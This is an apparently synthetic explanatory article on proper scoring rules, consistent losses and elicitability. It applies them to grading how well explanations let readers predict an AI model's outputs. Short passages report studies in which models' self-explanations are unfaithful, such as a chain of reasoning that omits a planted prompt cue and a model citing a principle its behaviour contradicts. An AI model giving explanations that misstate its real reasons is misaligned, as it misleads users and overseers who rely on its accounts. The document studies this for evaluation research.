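# Proper scoring rules for judging explanations as predictions of model behaviour

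## What does it mean to treat an explanation as a forecast?

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading predictions under which forecasters expect the best grade by reporting exactly what they believe. Statisticians developed the theory for uncertain quantities such as weather and prices, but it applies just as well to the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people, produce explanations of what a model does. One way to test an explanation is to give it to someone, ask them to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and grade their predictions. If the grading formula is badly chosen, that person can gain by reporting something they don't believe, and the grade then reflects tactics as well as the quality of the explanation.

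### The parts of the test

A model takes an input, such as an email, and returns an output, such as the label "spam". An explanation is any statement about the model that someone can use to predict its outputs on new inputs. It may be a paragraph of English, an if-then rule, a diagram of the circuit inside the network that produces the output, or a numerical estimate. The reader is the person, second language model or simple algorithm that turns the explanation into predictions. Papers also call the reader a predictor or a simulator. The target output is the quantity the reader tries to predict. The loss is a function that compares the prediction with the target output and returns a penalty, so lower is better.

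Write e for the explanation, x₁ to xₙ for the test inputs, and yᵢ for the model's output on xᵢ. The reader sees e and xᵢ and reports rᵢ. The score of the explanation, with that reader, is the average loss:

(1/n) × [L(r₁, y₁) + L(r₂, y₂) + … + L(rₙ, yₙ)]

The forecast's target is the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If a spam filter wrongly flags every message that contains the word "invoice", a good explanation lets the reader predict those false alarms too.

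Two restrictions keep the exercise from being trivial. The reader must not be able to run the model, because they could then look up the answer without using the explanation. The test inputs must also be held out, meaning that the reader has not seen the model's output on them and the explanation does not contain it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, cited three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and testing. LIME, one of the methods they examined, approximates a model near a single input with a weighted sum of a few features. Users normally see the predicted output next to the weights, so a reader with a LIME explanation of the test item can copy the answer.

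In their own experiment, Hase and Bansal tested students on different inputs from the ones they explained. Students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement to the explanations, though a second look at the same items might help a little by itself. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped on tabular data about people's incomes, and a method that compares inputs with typical cases helped when students had to predict the effect of edits to an input.

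### Simulatability

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used the word more strictly, for a model so simple that a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. The predictive sense became the usual one. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, trace it to Kim and colleagues in 2016.

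Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two experimental tasks that later work adopted. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what change to the input would produce a different one. Hase and Bansal made the second task scale better by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict what the model would do with the edited version.

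Most work on language models now uses that altered version. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader sees a passage, a question about it and the model's answer, then a different question about the same passage. The reader predicts the model's answer to the new question twice, once without the explanation and once with it.

### Prediction and the real reasons

A reader who predicts well has learned something about how the model behaves, but not necessarily why it behaves that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They insist on separating this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

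An explanation that does not allow accurate prediction of a model's behaviour on new inputs must fall short on faithfulness or completeness, where completeness means covering all of the model's behaviour. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) argue in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, that a faithful and complete explanation would by definition allow such prediction. The argument holds only if the reader can work through the explanation. A full copy of the model's parameters is complete, but a person could not use it to predict the model's behaviour by hand.

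An explanation can predict a model's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose we explain a language model's addition by saying that it adds two numbers column by column and carries the one, as children do at school. As long as the model adds correctly, a reader using this explanation will predict its sums perfectly. But in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three mid-sized language models add and found that the models represent numbers as a generalized helix, a sort of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. If they are right, the schoolroom explanation describes the wrong method, even though it predicts the sums correctly.

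Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Inferring a model's true reasons from good predictions requires this assumption. Addition is a plausible counterexample to the claim that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, since carrying digits and using points on a spiral can give the same sums. The converse, that the same reasoning implies the same predictions, is much safer, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from it that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. A bad score is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than a good score is for it, provided the reader was competent. Harder test inputs would help because a forgotten carry and a slightly misplaced point on a spiral would presumably produce different wrong answers, so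 a few of the model's mistakes could distinguish two explanations that predict the same correct sums.

Explanations can also mislead by omission. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a written chain of reasoning may be detailed enough for a reader to reproduce the model's answer and still leave out a cue that experimenters planted in the prompt. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) relay some researchers' view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with the predictor restricted to people or language-model judges. That view works if faithfulness requires only matching outputs, but Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires more. Hong and Roth themselves use simulatability as a measure of usefulness, which seems the safer reading.

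### Why the reader is uncertain

Many models always give the same output for the same input. Predictions about them can still use probabilities, because the probabilities describe the reader's knowledge rather than randomness in the model. Similarly, a person who has not seen how a coin landed is right to put the chance of heads at one half.

A language model's answers often also depend on real chance. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software around it commonly draws from them at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far this limits a reader's predictions. They put the same questions to two models many times and considered an oracle that always predicts each model's most likely answer. Even this oracle would remove only 77.8 per cent of the errors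 that readers made without an explanation for Qwen3-32B, and 91.0 per cent for gemma-3-27B-it (they call this share Normalized Simulatability Gain). The models' actual explanations removed about 35 per cent in both cases, so most of the remaining errors had causes other than chance.

One of them is that any explanation shorter than the model itself drops information, and the model's output on a new input may depend on what was dropped. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but whether the same model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill depends on what weight it assigns to a dollar bill. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call an input "unsimulatable" when a person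 cannot infer the model's output from the explanation, and they give it a blank symbol in place of a prediction. A blank discards partial knowledge. If a reader thinks the answer is probably yes, at perhaps 70 per cent, a probability can record that.

The reader may also doubt that the explanation is true, often with good reason. Mayne and colleagues had five language models act as readers, and between about 6 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model that wrote them, led all five to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved. Training a model to explain itself does not reliably solve this problem. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026),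 explanations from trained models helped weak readers and hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A reader who has seen a few such explanations should assign some probability to the next one being false.

### What should the reader report?

For example, a model might give each message a risk score from 0 to 10, and always give the same message the same score. According to the explanation, messages that ask for payment into a new account score 10 and ordinary business messages score 0. The new message is a routine reminder from a known supplier about an unpaid bill, with a note at the bottom that the supplier has changed banks.

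The reader thinks the model probably treats this as ordinary business, but the line about the bank might trigger the rule. The explanation may also be too crude, and the model may give borderline messages a middling score. The reader assigns probability 0.6 to a score of 0, 0.1 to a score of 4, and 0.3 to a score of 10.

Such an assignment of probabilities to the possible outputs, adding up to 1, is a probability distribution. When the reader reports a distribution, the report is a forecast. Often, though, the answer sheet has room for only one number, a point prediction, so the reader has to summarise the distribution. The reader could reasonably give its mode, mean or median. The mode is the single most probable score. The mean is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability; over a great many messages that looked just like this one, the average score would settle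 there. The median is a value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. For a lopsided belief like this one, the three may differ.

To choose among them the reader needs to know the cost of being wrong. The expected loss of a report is the penalty it would incur in each possible case, weighted by the probability of that case. For a report r in the running example it is

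0.6 × L(r, 0) + 0.1 × L(r, 4) + 0.3 × L(r, 10)

and the best report is the r that makes this sum smallest. Nothing further follows until somebody supplies L. Compare just two candidates. A report of 0 is exactly right six times in ten, but three times in ten it is wrong by the full width of the scale. A report of 4 is exactly right only one time in ten, and never wrong by more than 6. Under a loss that treats every miss alike, 0 beats 4. Under a loss that grows steeply with the size of the miss, 4 beats 0. The reader's beliefs about the model are identical in both cases.

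Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that some error measures can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. He simulated a volatile daily asset price and scored three forecasters on 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean for each day. An "optimist" and a "pessimist" knew nothing about the individual days and reported 5 and 0.05 every day, respectively. Under squared error the statistician won, with an average loss of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist won, with 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97. Under relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast, the optimist won.

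The statistician ran into trouble because she reported means to judges who were scoring something else. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who explain that people ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best", so some report means and others report medians or modes. An instruction to "predict what the model will output" is ambiguous in the same way. Gneiting recommends either telling the forecaster the loss in advance or asking for a named summary, such as the mean, and scoring it with a loss that suits it.

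The reader could also report the whole forecast, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, instead of summarising it. That keeps all the information, but the model will still produce just one score, and someone has to decide how large a penalty those three probabilities deserve if that score is 10. Under some penalty rules, the reader can expect a smaller penalty by reporting probabilities that differ from the ones he or she believes.

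## When does a loss reward honest prediction?

A simple loss for a forecast is one minus the probability the reader gave to the output that occurred. The reader who gives probability 0.6 to a risk score of 0, 0.1 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 10 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.54 if they report those probabilities. If they instead claim to be certain that the score will be 0, their expected loss falls to 0.40, so this loss rewards them for overstating their confidence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the same idea for continuous quantities under the name "linear score". They reject it "despite its intuitive appeal" because it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on whatever they think most likely.

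### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule S(P, y) is a loss that depends on the forecast P and the output y that then occurs. Its expected value under the reader's belief Q is

S(P, Q) = the sum, over all possible outputs y, of Q(y) × S(P, y)

The report comes first in the brackets and the belief second. For continuous outputs an integral replaces the sum. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and every Q

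which means that no report has a lower expected loss than the reader's actual belief. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. A rule that charges every forecast a loss of 1 is proper, since lying gains the reader nothing, but honesty gains them nothing either. Only a strictly proper rule gives the reader a positive reason to report Q.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". McCarthy first stated the condition clearly in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery, among others, use rewards instead of losses, which only reverses the inequality. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on y, does not change which report is best.

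An "honest" reader here is one who reports what they believe, whether or not the belief is right. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a spam filter flags nearly every message about a changed bank account. A reader who trusts the explanation reports a probability of 0.95 that the filter will flag the next one. If the filter actually flags one such message in five, this honest reader will do badly, and a reader who believed the same thing but dishonestly reported 0.2 would do well. A proper loss doesn't prevent this, and it shouldn't, because the test is supposed to expose bad explanations. It guarantees only that the reader, given what they believed, could not have expected to do better by reporting a different probability.

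The inequality is also useful when Q stands for the actual frequencies of the outputs, given what the reader sees. It then implies that a reader whose forecasts match those frequencies will, over enough test inputs, have an average loss at least as low as any other reader's. This matters when the reader is a language model, which may not be trying to minimise its loss. The evaluator can't rely on incentives, but can still expect a perfect forecaster to rank at the top.

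Even a strictly proper rule encourages human readers to predict honestly only if they want to minimize their expected loss. If the evaluator gives a single prize for the lowest total loss, a reader who is behind may prefer to gamble on extreme forecasts.

### Generalised entropy and divergence

Under a proper rule, the lowest expected loss open to a reader with belief Q is S(Q, Q). Statisticians call this the generalised entropy of Q and write it H(Q). It measures how hard the output is to predict for someone who believes Q. If the reader reports P instead, the extra expected loss is the divergence:

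d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(Q)

The divergence is never negative under a proper rule, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only when the report is honest. It resembles a distance between the report and the belief, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that swapping the two generally changes its value. For log loss, H is the Shannon entropy and d is the KL divergence.

McCarthy, the statistician Leonard Savage, and later Gneiting and Raftery showed that H is concave for every proper rule, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. They also showed that any concave function can be used to build a proper rule.

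### A proof for two outcomes

Let the output be 1 if the filter flags a message and 0 if it doesn't. The reader believes that the probability of a 1 is q and reports p. For each p, the scoring rule consists of two numbers, the loss S(p, 1) if the filter flags the message and the loss S(p, 0) if it doesn't. The expected loss is

S(p, q) = q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

For a fixed report p, the expected loss plotted against q is a straight line from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1. Each possible report gives a line, and a reader with belief q wants the report whose line is lowest at q.

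Now draw any smooth concave curve H over the same interval, and let the line for each report p be the tangent to the curve at p. A tangent to a concave curve never dips below the curve. At the point q, then, every line is at least as high as H(q). The tangent drawn at q itself touches the curve there, so its height is exactly H(q), and no other line can be lower. The honest report p = q therefore has the lowest expected loss, which is what propriety requires. In symbols, with H′(p) for the slope of the curve at p,

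S(p, q) = H(p) + H′(p) × (q − p) ≥ H(q) = S(q, q)

If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point. Every dishonest report then has a higher expected loss than the honest one, so the rule is strictly proper.

To get the actual losses, we read off the height of the tangent at the two edges of the graph:

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p) × H′(p)

S(p, 0) = H(p) − p × H′(p)

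For example, the curve H(p) = p(1 − p) is an arch that peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Its slope is 1 − 2p, so the formulas give losses of (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score for two outcomes. A reader who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21. If they report 0.9 instead, they expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the divergence, and on the graph it is the gap at 0.7 between the curve and the tangent drawn at 0.9.

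This construction produces every proper rule for two outcomes, apart from some technicalities about infinite losses. For any proper rule, the line for the honest report is the lowest at each q, so the honest expected losses form the lower edge of all the rule's lines. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, and the line for each report p touches that edge at p and never goes below it.

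The curve can have a corner, where several lines touch it without crossing, and any of them can be used. Zero-one loss, which is 1 if the outcome the reader called more likely fails to occur and 0 if it occurs, gives a curve like this. Its H(q) is the smaller of q and 1 − q, so the curve is two straight lines that meet in a corner at q = 0.5. Every report above 0.5 has the same line, so a reader who believes 0.7 has the same expected loss whether they report 0.7 or 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery therefore class zero-one loss as proper but not strictly proper.

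With more than two possible outputs, the same reasoning holds, but H is a surface over the set of all forecasts and tangent planes replace the tangent lines. McCarthy and Savage covered finite lists of outputs. Gneiting and Raftery proved the result for general sets of outcomes, including continuous ones. They use rewards instead of losses, so their functions are convex where the ones here are concave.

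Suppose that the filter flags 90 per cent of messages that mention a new account and 10 per cent of the rest, and that half of all messages mention one. A reader who knows only the overall rate reports 0.5 every time and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A reader who has learned the pattern from an explanation reports 0.9 for messages that mention a new account and 0.1 for the rest, and has an expected score of 0.09. The second reader's expected loss is no higher than the first's under any proper rule, because the average of a concave H at 0.9 and 0.1 is no higher than its value at 0.5. If an explanation raises a reader's expected loss under a proper rule, it has moved their forecasts further from the model's behaviour, as measured by that rule's divergence. The explanation may be false, or the reader may have misunderstood it.

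### Honesty with a single number

A point prediction can't convey the reader's whole belief, so we need a different definition of honesty for it. The evaluator first has to choose a functional, which is a summary of a belief, such as its mean, median, mode or variance.

A loss L(x, y) for point predictions is consistent for a functional if, whatever the reader believes, reporting that functional of their belief gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly consistent if no other report does equally well. A functional is elicitable if a strictly consistent loss exists for it. For example, squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median.

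These definitions explain why Gneiting wants evaluators to announce either the loss or the functional in advance. A loss is consistent for a functional exactly when that functional is the best report under the loss. If evaluators publish the loss, forecasters can work out the best report, but if they name the functional instead, they have to grade with a loss that is consistent for it. Without either announcement, the scores depend partly on how well forecasters guess how they will be graded.

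To show how much the guess can matter, Gneiting added a forecaster called "Mr. Bayes" to his simulation of asset prices, alongside the statistician and the two constant forecasters. Mr. Bayes has the same information about prices as the statistician but also knows which loss the evaluator will use. In the table, m is the true mean price on a given day, and the losses are averages over 100,000 days.

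| Loss | Mr. Bayes reports | Mr. Bayes's loss | Statistician's loss | Better of the two constant forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | m | 5.07 | 5.07 | 7.61 |
| Absolute error | 0.455 × m | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Absolute error ÷ forecast | 2.366 × m | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Absolute error ÷ actual price | almost 0 | 1.00 | 258,000 | 14,000 |

Mr. Bayes wins or ties in every row, although his beliefs never change. The loss in the last row, the absolute percentage error, divides by the actual price, so it becomes enormous whenever the price falls close to zero. His best report is therefore a tiny positive number, however high he expects the price to be. According to surveys that Gneiting cites, businesses use this loss very widely.

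The same thing can happen in a test of an explanation. Suppose an evaluator asks people to "predict the risk score" and grades them by absolute error. Two readers of the same explanation both hold the belief from the running example. One reports the mean, 3.4, and has an expected loss of 4.08, while the other reports the median, 0, and has an expected loss of 3.4. An evaluator who compared two explanations using one reader for each could mistake this difference in loss for a difference in the explanations' quality.

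Using several losses doesn't avoid the problem. Gneiting describes plans by the US Census Bureau to judge its population estimates by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. These two are consistent for different functionals, so the Bureau's statisticians could not design one set of estimates to minimise both. He accepts the use of several losses if all of them are consistent for the functional the evaluators asked for. Otherwise, he thinks forecasters should be free to submit a separate number for each loss.

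Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, add that an evaluator who chooses the loss after looking at the data can choose the one that produces the ranking they want. A researcher comparing their own explanation method with a rival's has a motive to do so. They also suggest that an evaluator who knows how much harm a wrong prediction does should use that harm as the loss. Naming a functional is for cases where the harm is unclear.

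### Turning a loss for numbers into a rule for forecasts

Some readers may not know how to calculate the right summary. If they can report a full forecast P, the evaluator can do the calculation for them, by computing the functional T(P) and applying a consistent loss to the result:

S(P, y) = L(T(P), y)

Gneiting shows that this rule is always proper. T(Q) is the best number for a reader who believes Q, and reporting Q honestly is one way to make the evaluator compute it. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) includes a more general version, in which the evaluator takes whichever action would be best if the forecast were correct and scores the reader by the resulting loss. The generalised entropy of a forecast is then the lowest expected loss that any action could achieve under that forecast.

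A rule that scores only a summary of a forecast is generally not strictly proper, because different forecasts can have the same summary. If the evaluator applies squared error to the mean, a reader who expects a risk score of 0 or 10 with equal probability gets the same loss as a reader who is certain of a 5, so the evaluator can't tell from the loss how sure either reader is.

Adding a penalty for vagueness, such as the variance of the forecast, doesn't fix this. Statisticians have proposed a criterion of this kind for choosing between models, and Gneiting and Raftery show that it isn't proper. In the running example, the variance of the reader's belief is 20.04. If the reader reports that belief honestly, the variance counts twice, once as expected squared error and once as the penalty, so their expected loss is 40.08. Claiming to be certain of a score of 3.4 removes the penalty and reduces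 the expected loss to 20.04, the lowest they can achieve, even though they give that score zero probability.

### Why nobody can ask for the variance alone

An evaluator who wants to know only how uncertain the reader is might ask for the variance as a single number, but no loss makes the true variance the uniquely best report for every belief.

To see why, suppose such a loss L(v, y) existed, where v is the reported variance and y is the output. A reader who is certain that the output will be 0 has a belief with variance 0, so v = 0 must be their best report, which means L(0, 0) ≤ L(v, 0) for every v. By the same reasoning, a reader who is certain that the output will be 1 must also do best by reporting 0, so L(0, 1) ≤ L(v, 1) for every v.

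Now consider a reader who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely. The mean of this belief is 0.5 and each outcome is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25. The expected loss from reporting v is the average of L(v, 0) and L(v, 1). Both are minimized at v = 0, so their average is too. A report of 0 is therefore at least as good as the true answer of 0.25, which contradicts the assumption that the true answer is uniquely best.

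The same reasoning gives a general test, credited to Kent Osband's 1985 work. If a functional is elicitable and has the same value for two beliefs, it must also have that value for every mixture of them. Statisticians call this property convex level sets. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, proves the result in a few lines by averaging two inequalities, as in the variance example. The mean passes the test, since mixing two beliefs with a mean of 5 always gives another belief with a mean of 5.

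The evaluator can still get the variance by asking for the mean as well. The variance equals the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y, and squared error can elicit both of those means. A reader who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely would report 0.5 for y and 0.5 for y², and the evaluator would calculate 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. It is also possible to ask directly for a mean m and a variance v, and to charge

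(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)²

The second term is squared error for y², with v + m² as the prediction. Asking for both m and v removes the contradiction because a reader certain of 0 now reports m = 0 and v = 0, while a reader certain of 1 reports m = 1 and v = 0. Since their reports differ, the undecided reader no longer has to give the same report as they do.

If the model's outputs are random, the evaluator can also run the model twice independently on the same input. Half the squared difference between the two outputs equals, on average, the variance of the model's outputs on that input. The evaluator can ask the reader to predict half the squared difference and grade the prediction by squared error. This tests the reader's estimate of the model's randomness, but not their uncertainty about a deterministic model, since two runs of such a model never differ.

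An evaluator who worries about rare, extreme outputs might ask for the average of the highest 5 per cent. This quantity, called conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall in finance, is not elicitable either. Gneiting proved this, again by finding two beliefs that have the same value but whose mixture has a different one. Fissler and Ziegel study losses for predicting expected shortfall together with the threshold where the highest 5 per cent begins, much as one asks for the variance together with the mean.

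Whether the mode is elicitable depends on the kind of output. Gneiting wrote that he did not know whether it was elicitable for continuous quantities, and Fissler and Ziegel report that Heinrich proved in 2014 that it is not. For discrete outputs such as labels, a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one elicits the mode.

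## What do squared error and absolute error reward?

Many target outputs are numbers, such as a risk score or the strength of a signal inside a network. Evaluators usually grade predictions of them by squared error, (r − y)², or absolute error, |r − y|, where r is the reader's report and y is the model's output. Both losses are zero for a perfect prediction and grow with the size of the miss, but a reader who is unsure of the output may have to report very different numbers to do well under each. In the running example, the reader gives probability 0.6 to a risk score of 0, 0.1 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 10. Their best report is 3.4 under squared error and 0 under absolute error.

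### Squared error and the mean

Write m for the mean of the reader's belief. The gap between the report and the output splits into two parts, r − y = (r − m) + (m − y), and squaring it gives

(r − y)² = (r − m)² + 2(r − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

To get the expected loss, average each term over the possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging leaves (r − m)² unchanged, because it does not depend on y. The middle term vanishes, because m − y averages to zero. The average of (m − y)² is the variance. So

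expected squared error = variance + (r − m)²

The variance doesn't depend on what the reader reports, so they do best by reporting m, which makes (r − m)² zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the same derivation for when the reader reports a full forecast and the evaluator reduces it to its mean.

In the running example the mean is 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.4 and the variance is 20.04. A report of 3.4 therefore has an expected squared error of 20.04. A report of 0 adds 3.4² = 11.56 to this, for a total of 31.6.

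The reader is certain that the model will not output 3.4. If they considered only scores they think possible, they would choose 4, with an expected loss of 20.4. If the answer sheet accepted only whole numbers, they would do best with 3, which is nearest to the mean, although they think a 3 is impossible too. Squared error rewards reporting the probability-weighted mean of the possible outputs, which does not imply that the output will be close to that mean.

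The equation also holds if we replace the reader's belief with the actual distribution of outputs, given what the reader sees. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) uses this to compare rules for making predictions. Under squared error, the expected loss of any rule exceeds that of the best rule by the average squared distance between their predictions. If the scores for messages like the one in the example actually average 5, a reader who reports 3.4 has an expected loss 1.6² = 2.56 higher than one who reports 5, however widely the scores vary. The result applies to anything that produces numbers, including a simplified circuit that computes its own predictions.

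Squared error is one of a large family of losses that reward reporting the mean. Take any smooth convex function φ, meaning a curve that never dips below its tangents, and define

L(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r) × (y − r)

This is the height of the curve at y above the tangent drawn at r. Statisticians call such a loss a Bregman loss, and φ(y) = y² gives squared error. To see that the mean is the best report, subtract the expected loss of reporting m from the expected loss of reporting r. The average of φ(y) is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves

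φ(m) − φ(r) − φ′(r) × (m − r)

which is the height of the curve at m above the tangent at r, and so is never negative. Gneiting credits Savage with proving the converse in 1971. Under some smoothness conditions, every loss that is consistent for the mean is a Bregman loss. Savage also showed that squared error is the only one, apart from multiples of it, that depends just on the gap between report and output.

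The others can treat overestimates and underestimates differently. For outputs that are never negative, φ(y) = y log y gives the loss

L(r, y) = y log(y/r) − y + r

In the running example, reports of 0.4 and 6.4 are both 3 away from the mean, so both have an expected squared error of 29.04. Under this other loss, the expected loss is 7.58 for 0.4 and 4.15 for 6.4. The best report is still the mean, 3.4, which has an expected loss of 3.30. A report of 0 has an infinite loss if the score is anything else, so a reader who sees any chance of a positive score has to report a positive number.

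### Absolute error and the median

Suppose the reader raises their report by a tiny amount h. If the output is below the report, the error grows by h, and if the output is above it, the error shrinks by h. The expected absolute error therefore changes at the rate

(probability that y is below r) − (probability that y is above r)

If the output is continuous and F(r) is the probability that it is at or below the report r, then the expected absolute error changes at the rate F(r) − (1 − F(r)) = 2F(r) − 1 as r increases. This rate is negative when F(r) is below one half and positive when F(r) is above one half, so the expected error is lowest at the median, where half of the probability lies on each side of the report.

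When the possible outputs are separate values, the expected loss has no single slope at any of them, because the graph of |r − y| has a corner at r = y. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) handles this by allowing a range of slopes at a corner and looking for a point where the range includes zero. We can do this by checking the slope of the expected loss on either side of each possible output. In the running example, the slope is −1 below 0, 0.2 between 0 and 4, 0.4 between 4 and 10, and 1 above 10. The expected loss falls until 0 and rises from there, so 0 is the best report.

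| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 | 3.4 |
| 3.4 | 20.04 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 6.6 |

(The mean and the lowest expected absolute error are both 3.4 because no score is negative, which makes the average distance from 0 equal to the average score.)

The report of 0 conceals the 30 per cent chance of a 10, since a reader who was certain of a 0 would report the same number. The median would also stay at 0 if the scale went higher and the reader moved that 30 per cent from 10 to 10,000, because the median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it.

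If a belief is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so the reader can report the same number under either loss. If it is lopsided, the choice of loss can reverse a ranking. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) describes two statistical models of a lopsided quantity, one trained with absolute error to predict medians and the other with squared error to predict means. Each model beats the other under the loss it was trained with. This matters when evaluators use an algorithm as the reader, because algorithms that predict numbers typically learn from one of these two losses (Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Huber quantile regression networks*). A reader trained with squared error will tend to report means even if the evaluator grades it by absolute error.

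A belief may have more than one median. Suppose the reader instead gives probability 0.5 to a score of 0, 0.2 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 10. For any report between 0 and 4, the probabilities below and above it are both 0.5, so every report from 0 to 4 has the same expected absolute error, 3.8. Two readers with this belief could report 0 and 4, and both would be honest. An evaluator can ask for the lowest median, but absolute error doesn't reward the reader for complying. A small change in belief can also move the median a long way. Moving 0.01 of probability from 4 to 0 makes 0 the only median, and moving it from 0 to 4 makes 4 the only median. Either change moves the mean by only 0.04. Ties like this are more likely on scales with few values, especially if readers think in round probabilities.

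### The pinball loss and other quantiles

Absolute error charges the same for overestimates and underestimates. If we charge different rates, the best report moves away from the median. Choose a number α between 0 and 1 and let

L(r, y) = α × (y − r) if y is at or above r

L(r, y) = (1 − α) × (r − y) if y is below r

This is the pinball loss. When the reader raises the report slightly, the expected loss changes at the rate (1 − α) × F(r) − α × (1 − F(r)), which simplifies to F(r) − α. The best report is therefore the α-quantile, the point where the probability of an outcome at or below the report reaches α. When α is 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and the best report is the median.

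With α = 0.9, an underestimate is penalised nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. In the running example, a report of 0 has an expected loss of 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06. A report of 4 overestimates by 4 with probability 0.6 and underestimates by 6 with probability 0.3, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.86. A report of 10 cannot be an underestimate, and its expected loss is 0.1 × 6.6 = 0.66, so the reader should report 10. An evaluator who asked for the 0.9-quantile would learn that a high score is possible, which the median does not show, but would not learn that 0 is the most likely result.

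The pinball loss belongs to a wider family of losses that reward the α-quantile. Gneiting describes how the evaluator can apply any increasing function to both the report and the output before calculating the loss, and the α-quantile remains the best report. This works because an increasing function keeps the outputs in the same order. If a team starts recording the square of each risk score, the reader can square their old median to get the new one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) counts this as an advantage of the median over the mean. Under squared error, the reader's answer depends on the scale the evaluator chose. In the running example, the mean score is 3.4, but the mean of the squared scores is 31.6, whose square root is about 5.6.

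### Outputs that are usually zero

Interpretability researchers often try to explain features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that seem to respond to something recognisable, such as place names. A feature's activation on a word measures how strongly it responds. Many features are sparse, meaning their activation is zero on almost all text. An explanation should help a reader predict where the feature is active and how strongly.

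Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 4 per cent of the words in a test set and 0 on the rest. One explanation is that the feature is never active, and another is that it responds to place names. Place names make up 10 per cent of the test words, and the feature is active on 40 per cent of them and on no other words. A reader who knows these rates and predicts the mean activation will give 4 for each place name and 0 for every other word.

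| Explanation | Report | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 on every word, the overall mean | 0.77 | 3.84 |
| "Never active" | 0 on every word | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| "Place names" | 4 on place names, 0 elsewhere | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| "Place names" | 0 on every word | 0.40 | 4.00 |

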